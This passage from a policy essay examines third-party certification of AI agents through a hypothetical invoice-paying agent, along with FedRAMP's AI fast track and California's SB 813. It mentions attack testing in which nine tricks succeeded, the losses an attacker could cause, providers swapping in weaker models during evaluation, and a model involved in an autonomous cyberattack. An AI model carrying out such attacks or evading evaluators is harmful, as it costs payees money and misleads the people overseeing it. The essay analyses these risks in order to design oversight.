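| Conditions of use | The agent has its own login; the bank's limits stay on; the customer keeps tamper-evident logs for a year; a clerk compares payments with deliveries every week |
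| Changes that suspend it | Any change to the model, instructions, tools, permissions or limits; a failed retest; gaps in the logs; an unexplained serious incident |
| Expiry | Six months after issue |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours, the vendor reports any successful attack and any week with more than $5,000 in wrong payments; suppliers can report too |
| Revocation | A public register shows the status, date and reason; customers hear within 24 hours |
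| Assessor | Chosen at random from a qualified pool and paid from a central fund, with a 20% chance of a recheck; independence grades 3, 2 and 2 |

A buyer can use these entries to estimate the risk of wrong payments. One failure in 3,000 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.16%, by the same reasoning that gives 0.1% for no failures. At 200 payments a day, that means at most about one wrong payment every three days, each for no more than $500.

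The certificate gives no failure rate for attacks, because a criminal who found one of the nine tricks that worked would keep using it. The bank's limit protects the buyer instead. An attacker could take up to $100,000 in a five-day week before the clerk's comparison with deliveries revealed the theft. A buyer who can't afford that loss needs a lower limit or a daily comparison.

Scope has its own entry because harm to outsiders is easy to leave out. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the digital rights advocacy group CDT, warns that a badly built assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most. The agent's mistakes can leave suppliers unpaid, even though they don't choose the agent and may never see the certificate, so they should be able to report incidents themselves.

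The register should show failed attempts as well as certificates. If a test allows at most one error in 3,000 trials, an agent with a true failure rate of 0.16% has about a 5% chance of passing. If its vendor submits 20 slightly different versions with that same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

### Suspension and recertification

Brundage and colleagues argue that a certificate should become invalid automatically when one of its assumptions fails. In the model certificate, software compares the running agent with the listed fingerprints and suspends the certificate if they differ. This works for instructions and tools, but the model usually runs on another company's computers. Brundage and colleagues report that AI providers have sometimes substituted weaker versions under heavy load without telling evaluators. To detect this, the vendor could send the model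 a fixed set of questions every hour and look for a statistical change in the answers, though this might miss small changes.

A suspended certificate means that nobody has tested the current version, which may be fine. A revoked one means that the claim was false or that the vendor broke the rules, for example by hiding an incident. If suspension stopped all payments, customers would press the certifier not to suspend, much as agencies' reliance on GCC High made it hard for FedRAMP to refuse authorization. The bank would do better to lower the limit to perhaps $100 per payment until the retest.

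The bank would need to know the certificate's status and have a reason to act on it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a rule that could provide both. An online service would have to let a certified agent act for a user who authorized it, but could refuse an agent that lacked certification or broke the conditions. An agent whose certificate was revoked would therefore lose its guaranteed access. So far the proposal is an economic model with illustrative simulations, and putting it into practice would probably require a law or a strong industry agreement.

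The retest should depend on what changed. After an edit to the instructions, the assessor could test the agent on 3,000 new invoices and repeat every attack that had ever worked. For a new model, people would also need to try new attacks, since its weaknesses may be different. A higher spending limit needs a new decision about risk even if the agent is the same. Brundage and colleagues note that experts don't yet agree on how large a change should trigger recertification. Suspending the certificate whenever the model changes is cautious and will sometimes delay a harmless improvement.

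### Who could afford it?

At $1,500 per person per day, six testers working for ten days would cost $90,000. Building a realistic inbox and bank and reviewing the logs might bring the total to $150,000. Rechecks in Gujarat cost about 19% of the audit fee, and the same share would add about $28,000 here. A vendor with 300 customers would pay about $600 per customer, while a vendor with three would pay about $60,000 per customer. Both would have to pay again six months later.

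Assessors could lower these costs by sharing one test environment for all invoice agents. They could also offer a cheaper, narrower certificate, such as one confirming only that the bank's limits work and the agent can't change them. This would suit small vendors as long as the register clearly shows that nobody tested the agent's judgment.

There's no good answer for a company that builds an agent for its own use, because it has no other customers to share the cost of certification. It would probably do better to set strict limits on the agent and run its own trials.

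### Can the vendor keep its secrets?

The assessor has to see the agent's instructions, its failures and real invoices, all of which somebody wants to keep private. Many of these privacy concerns can be managed. Customers can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that the instructions haven't changed, without seeing the instructions themselves. The public certificate can give the number of successful attacks without explaining how they worked, while the rechecker sees everything under a confidentiality agreement. Companies already let outsiders examine sensitive documents in controlled rooms before a merger.

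Secure hardware may also help by protecting both the assessor's tests and the company's model during an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of such hardware with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. So far the trial has involved only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Getting access to the underlying model is harder. The agent's vendor usually rents the model and can't give an assessor access to its internals, and the model's developer may refuse. If it does, the certificate can only state that the assessor relied on the developer's word. Attacks that still work also have to stay secret, because publishing them would put every customer at risk, but outside researchers can't judge whether the testers' attacks were any good without seeing them.

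### Too few assessors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety evaluations of advanced AI. Suppose 300 of them worked only on certification, in 50 teams of six. If each team took a month per certificate and had one month off a year, they could complete 550 certificates a year. Since each certificate lasts six months, that would keep only 275 agents certified at a time. Assigning teams at random would also make little difference if only two teams in the country knew how to attack payment agents.

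Ordinary IT auditors could check logins, limits and logs, leaving specialists free to run the attacks. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academic researchers as part-time auditors. Better pay might also attract auditors. Several of Gujarat's best-regarded auditors had cut back on audits because they couldn't do accurate ones at a profit, and when researchers offered a proper fee, more auditors volunteered than they could use.

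AI testers could expand capacity much faster, and they should work well for ordinary trials with known right answers. They are less reliable for testing how an agent handles attacks, because they may share its blind spots. More assessors would also need more supervision. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, although her firm sells these assessments. Brundage and colleagues want an official body that can inspect auditors' work and revoke their accreditation, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

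None of this will produce enough skilled people within a year or two. Until there are enough, certifiers would have to reserve full testing for the agents that can do the most damage and turn others away. If buyers still demanded certificates for every agent, assessors would have a strong incentive to test less thoroughly.

### What if the agent changes every week?

The attack trials in the model certificate take ten working days, so if an agent changes weekly, the tested version would be out of date before the trials finished. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes the same problem for advanced AI in general, where systems evolve faster than the methods for evaluating them.

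A vendor could keep one certified version running for several months and offer weekly updates only to customers who want them. The vendor would install urgent security fixes at once, and the bank would apply the lower payment limit until the retest. Automated trials could run overnight after each update.

The register could also track each claim separately. Lupo and colleagues propose linking every claim about an AI system to its own evidence, so that a failed check affects only the claims that depend on it. They mapped Australia's AI guidelines to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to show how this might work. For the invoice agent, a buyer might see in the register that accuracy was last tested a day ago, but that the attack test was last run seven weeks and five updates ago.

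There is no good answer yet for attacks. Human testers can't examine a new version every week, and repeating old attacks shows only that those attacks still fail. Freezing the agent doesn't solve the problem, because criminals will keep looking for new tricks and the model's developer may withdraw the old version. Between attack tests, the buyer has to rely mainly on the bank's $500 limit, which stays the same however often the vendor updates the agent.

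## Would certification mainly speed deployment?

Even a reliable certificate could increase the total harm from AI agents. A certificate like the hypothetical one for the invoice agent would make each agent less risky. But it would also reassure companies that might otherwise have kept their clerks, and it might lead some customers to give their agents bigger jobs.

### How safer agents can do more harm

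A simple model separates these effects:

total expected harm = deployments × failures per deployment × loss per failure

Suppose 1,000 companies use an invoice agent, each agent makes ten wrong payments a year, and each wrong payment costs $500. The losses come to $5 million a year. Certification then cuts wrong payments by 40%, to six per agent, and the number of companies using the agent triples. Although each agent is safer, the losses rise to 3,000 × 6 × $500, or $9 million a year, which is 1.8 times as much as before.

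If certification multiplies deployments by *m* and cuts the failure rate by a fraction *r*, total harm changes by a factor of *m*(1 − *r*). It falls only if

*r* > 1 − 1/*m*

If deployments triple, failures per deployment have to fall by more than two-thirds for total harm to fall. If failures per deployment fall by 40%, total harm rises once deployments grow by more than two-thirds.

The loss per failure may change too. A reassured customer might raise the agent's payment limit from $500 to $1,000. If the average wrong payment doubled as a result, total harm would be 3.6 times the original. A certificate that is valid only while a strict limit is in place could instead lower the loss per failure.

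The model leaves out benefits, so more total harm isn't necessarily a bad result. If each certified agent saves its owner $20,000 a year and causes $3,000 in losses, the 2,000 extra agents save $40 million and cause $6 million in losses. But the owners get the savings, while some of the losses fall on suppliers who had no say. The comparison also works much less well for rare disasters, such as an agent helping someone attack a power grid.

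The model also leaves out the uncertified agents that certified ones replace. If competition would have pushed 2,500 companies into using uncertified agents anyway, certification raises deployments only from 2,500 to 3,000, so *m* is 1.2 and total harm falls by 28%. Much of the disagreement about certification is therefore about whether buyers would deploy agents without a certificate.

### FedRAMP's priority route for AI

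The US government has used certification to speed up AI adoption. On August 12, 2025, the council of federal chief information officers urgently asked FedRAMP to prioritize conversational AI services, and FedRAMP opened a priority route six days later. GSA (2025) announced that the route would streamline AI adoption across government and that the 20x pilot was cutting approval times "from months to a few weeks".

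Under FedRAMP's (2025) criteria, a service must offer conversational AI for routine use by federal workers and have business features such as single sign-on and access controls. The provider must keep customers' data separate, already sell through GSA's purchasing program, and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. At least five large agencies must want the service, or the council must recommend it. None of the criteria covers how often the AI gives wrong answers or follows planted instructions. FedRAMP also promised providers extra support after approval "to encourage adoption".

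ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list, and it planned to finish the low level by early November 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced approval at the moderate level on April 27, 2026, 252 days after the route opened. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP AI Prioritization* (2026) puts the average FedRAMP authorization at 223 days in fiscal year 2023 and 289 days in 2024. By that measure the priority route was not fast, but the averages may leave out the early stages of a process that could take two to three years. The two-month target applied only to the low level, and a government shutdown kept FedRAMP from meeting providers for six weeks.

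By early November 2026, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government had pilot certifications, and Perplexity had full certification. Some of Anthropic's products had started the process, according to Will. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot-certified products widely, but it lacks the data to show this. So nobody can yet estimate *m* for AI in the federal government. Some of the growth would surely have happened anyway, since Knox Systems reports that agencies were already getting AI models through government clouds with earlier approvals.

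One FedRAMP approval can also give agencies access to models that didn't exist when FedRAMP granted it. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached agencies in August through the ChatGPT service that FedRAMP had already authorized. This came weeks after one of those models was involved in an autonomous cyberattack. An official who read "FedRAMP authorized" as a judgment on the model would have been mistaken, though this isn't evidence that anyone broke FedRAMP's rules.

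### What sellers expect from a certificate

Companies that sell certified products, or help others get certified, expect certificates to increase sales. OpenAI tells agencies in its announcement that they can review its evidence "without starting from scratch", then explains how to buy. Coalfire's *Your express lane to FedRAMP authorization for AI services* calls the priority route a "strategic fast pass". Knox Systems offers authorization in about 90 days at about 90% lower cost. These sales pitches show what the companies think buyers want, but they don't show how many extra sales a certificate brings.

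Some sellers also give buyers useful advice. Fin, which makes a customer service agent, tells buyers that about 90% of what a vendor's certificates cover is familiar, such as data handling, and the other 10% is specific to AI. For the AI-specific part, Fin thinks frequent attacks by outside testers reveal more than a single audit. Fin benefits from this advice because it holds an AIUC-1 certificate, which requires quarterly tests. The advice is still good, because buyers who follow it will pay more attention to how the agent behaves.

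Surveys of buyers can't establish how much certification affects sales. A buyer who names security as the main obstacle may have others, such as price, and may still not buy once a certificate removes the security concern.

### The case for certificates

Supporters of certification make three practical arguments. One certificate can replace the questionnaires that each customer would otherwise send a vendor. Certification can reward careful vendors, as long as it is hard for careless ones to get. Test results can also help insurers set prices, which is central to AIUC's business.

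Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI, makes a more ambitious argument. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman thinks AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Fathom quotes him as saying that a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes" will work instead. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces Fathom's case to California legislators, which cites accounting standards, NIST's cybersecurity frameworks and LEED, a certificate for green buildings, as successful models. Only LEED is much of a precedent for certifying products, since the accounting standards board and NIST write standards but don't certify anyone. SOC 2 is a closer match to a competitive market of verifiers, and competition there produced some very cheap reports.

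Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that outside audits could build trust in AI, benefiting both its developers and the companies that use it. Bogen also co-wrote the center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If both points are right, audits could build trust before anyone knows how to make them reliable.

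### The case against

In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (2026), Renee Dudley of ProPublica, which investigated GCC High, thinks the government is repeating with AI the mistakes it made with the cloud. She warns about "free" offers from technology companies, cuts to FedRAMP, and assessors who work for the companies they assess. The GCC High case supports part of this, because the product's wide use made it harder to refuse certification.

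Certificates may also make buyers careless. The Carnegie Endowment warned that they could leave cloud customers overconfident. Suppose an uncertified agent makes ten wrong payments a year and a clerk catches five of them. A certified agent makes six, but the clerk now checks half as often and catches only a quarter, so 4.5 get through on average. The certified agent makes 40% fewer errors, but only 10% fewer get through. If the clerk stops checking altogether, all six get through, compared with five before certification. GAO found that agencies often neglected to monitor approved cloud services, though it had no similar unapproved services to compare them with.

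Certification may also protect established companies. Knox Systems, which is not a critic of FedRAMP's priority route, says only a few services have qualified for it because vendors have to build relationships with agencies years before applying. FedRAMP has a reasonable case for starting with the most widely wanted services, especially with so few reviewers. But if most agencies end up with the same two or three models, a single flaw could affect all of them at once.

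Finally, voluntary certificates could replace stronger rules. A careless vendor can choose not to apply. Some of the strongest advocates of outside testing therefore want it to be compulsory. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed. In 2024, the company wanted government and industry to develop a testing system gradually. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests of the most powerful models and for blocking the release of any that fail.

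TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed California's certification bill because it "lacks clear incentives and sufficient guardrails" and would create uncertainty for a young industry. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill even when it offered companies immunity from lawsuits. Businesses would probably have been keener on the bill if they had thought certificates would do nothing except increase their sales.

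### Immunity in exchange for certification

The March 2025 version of that bill, SB 813, would have had California's attorney general choose private organizations to certify AI models and applications. These certifiers would have audited their own independence. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its certificate would have been a full defense in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), Fathom sponsored the bill and named itself as one of the few organizations qualified to become a certifier.

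The law firm Pillsbury said such a certificate could be a "strategic asset that delivers legal protection and reputational advantage". Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that the arrangement wouldn't remove all risk but would create "a system of less risk than the industry standard". The Judiciary Committee's analysts objected that immunity discourages companies from taking care and leaves injured people to bear losses they didn't cause, but the committee passed the bill 10 to 0.

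The effect on care depends on how well the courts work and how strict the certifier is. Suppose a vendor's agents cause $2 million a year in losses to other people, and a safeguard that costs $300,000 a year would halve them. If victims recover half their losses in court, the safeguard saves the vendor $500,000 a year in compensation, so the vendor buys it. With full immunity, the safeguard saves the vendor nothing, so the vendor won't buy it unless the certifier requires it.

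Now suppose victims recover only 20% of their losses, because many never sue or can't prove who was at fault. The $300,000 safeguard would save the vendor only $200,000, so the vendor doesn't buy it and pays $400,000 in compensation. A strict certifier could improve on this by requiring the safeguard in return for immunity. The vendor would save $100,000 by accepting, minus the price of the certificate, so it would accept if the certificate costs less than that. Losses would fall to $1 million. Even without compensation, victims as a group would be better off, because they bore $1.6 million before.

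So Fathom's original idea could work where the courts are weak and certifiers are strict. But if a lenient certifier sells the same immunity for $50,000 without requiring the safeguard, the vendor will choose that certifier. Victims then lose the full $2 million and recover nothing. Immunity also makes a lenient certificate much more valuable to the vendor than one that only impresses customers. And a vendor that doesn't have to pay for the harm its agents cause has less reason to limit how many it sells, so immunity can raise *m* while lowering *r*.

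### What California enacted

Legislators gradually removed the legal protection. An earlier version of the bill would have created a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would side with the certified company on some point unless the injured person proved otherwise. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much milder version on September 9, 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. In the example, if an audit cut the share of losses that victims recover from 50% to 40%, the safeguard would still save the vendor $400,000 and be worth buying.

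The law is voluntary. A state agency will designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organizations, or IVOs. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria, although the law takes effect a year earlier, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Fathom (2026) reports that on November 18 Newsom released a plan for carrying out the state's new AI laws. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors.

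An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but it can still lose a client by being strict. The July version of the bill would have had a state commission write a minimum and an advanced safety standard, but the final law dropped both. Each IVO proposes its own measures and methods when it applies, so two IVOs could pass agents with quite different levels of risk. The state can suspend an IVO for conflicts of interest or poor work, which should deter the worst abuses.

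### A compulsory version in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, uses IVOs very differently. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), AI developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development would have to retain a federally licensed IVO. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. An IVO that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to report it within 72 hours, and the secretary of commerce could then suspend the model.

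Compulsory checks of this kind are less likely to increase deployment, because a company can't use them to stand out from competitors that have to pass them too. The power to suspend a model could even push *m* below 1. But the bill covers only the companies that build the most powerful models, so it wouldn't apply to a small vendor whose agent pays invoices.

The bill would also stop states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports for these developers. This is an example of verification replacing other rules, although the federal rules would be stricter than some of the state laws they replaced. An earlier draft, described in IAPP's *A view from DC*, would have protected the IVOs themselves from liability. That protection might attract more firms to the work, but an IVO that can't be sued for careless assessments has less reason to avoid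 them. The summary of the bill as introduced doesn't mention this protection. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on July 23 and pending in a House committee.

### How to tell safety from sales

Certifiers and vendors can easily count certificates and new customers, but both numbers would rise even if the agents became no safer. Other observations would help show whether certification improved safety.

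| Observation | If certificates only speed sales | If they also make agents safer |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first meeting to signed contract | Shorter | Shorter |
| Applicants' results | Nearly all pass, mostly after editing documents | Some fail, and others have to change the agent |
| Surprise tests by outsiders | Certified agents fail as often as similar uncertified ones | Certified agents fail less often |
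| Losses per 1,000 agents after a large buyer makes all its vendors certify | About the same | Lower |

The last comparison is the most informative because it avoids selection bias, as the St. James's Place requirement did. Researchers have to count losses to suppliers and other outsiders, who may never file a claim. They should also record how much checking buyers do themselves, since an agent that fails less often may still cause more damage if nobody is watching it.

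Even a clear fall in losses per agent wouldn't show that total harm had fallen. Researchers would also have to count the agents and estimate how many there would have been without certification. A government could make this easier by requiring certification at a randomly chosen half of its agencies a year before the rest. Researchers could then compare the number of agents and the losses in the two groups.

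Neither FedRAMP nor California is set up to produce this evidence. FedRAMP lacks usage data even for the AI services it fast-tracked. Under SB 813, each IVO must send the state a yearly report on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but it doesn't have to report how many systems failed its assessments or how many of those that passed later caused harm.
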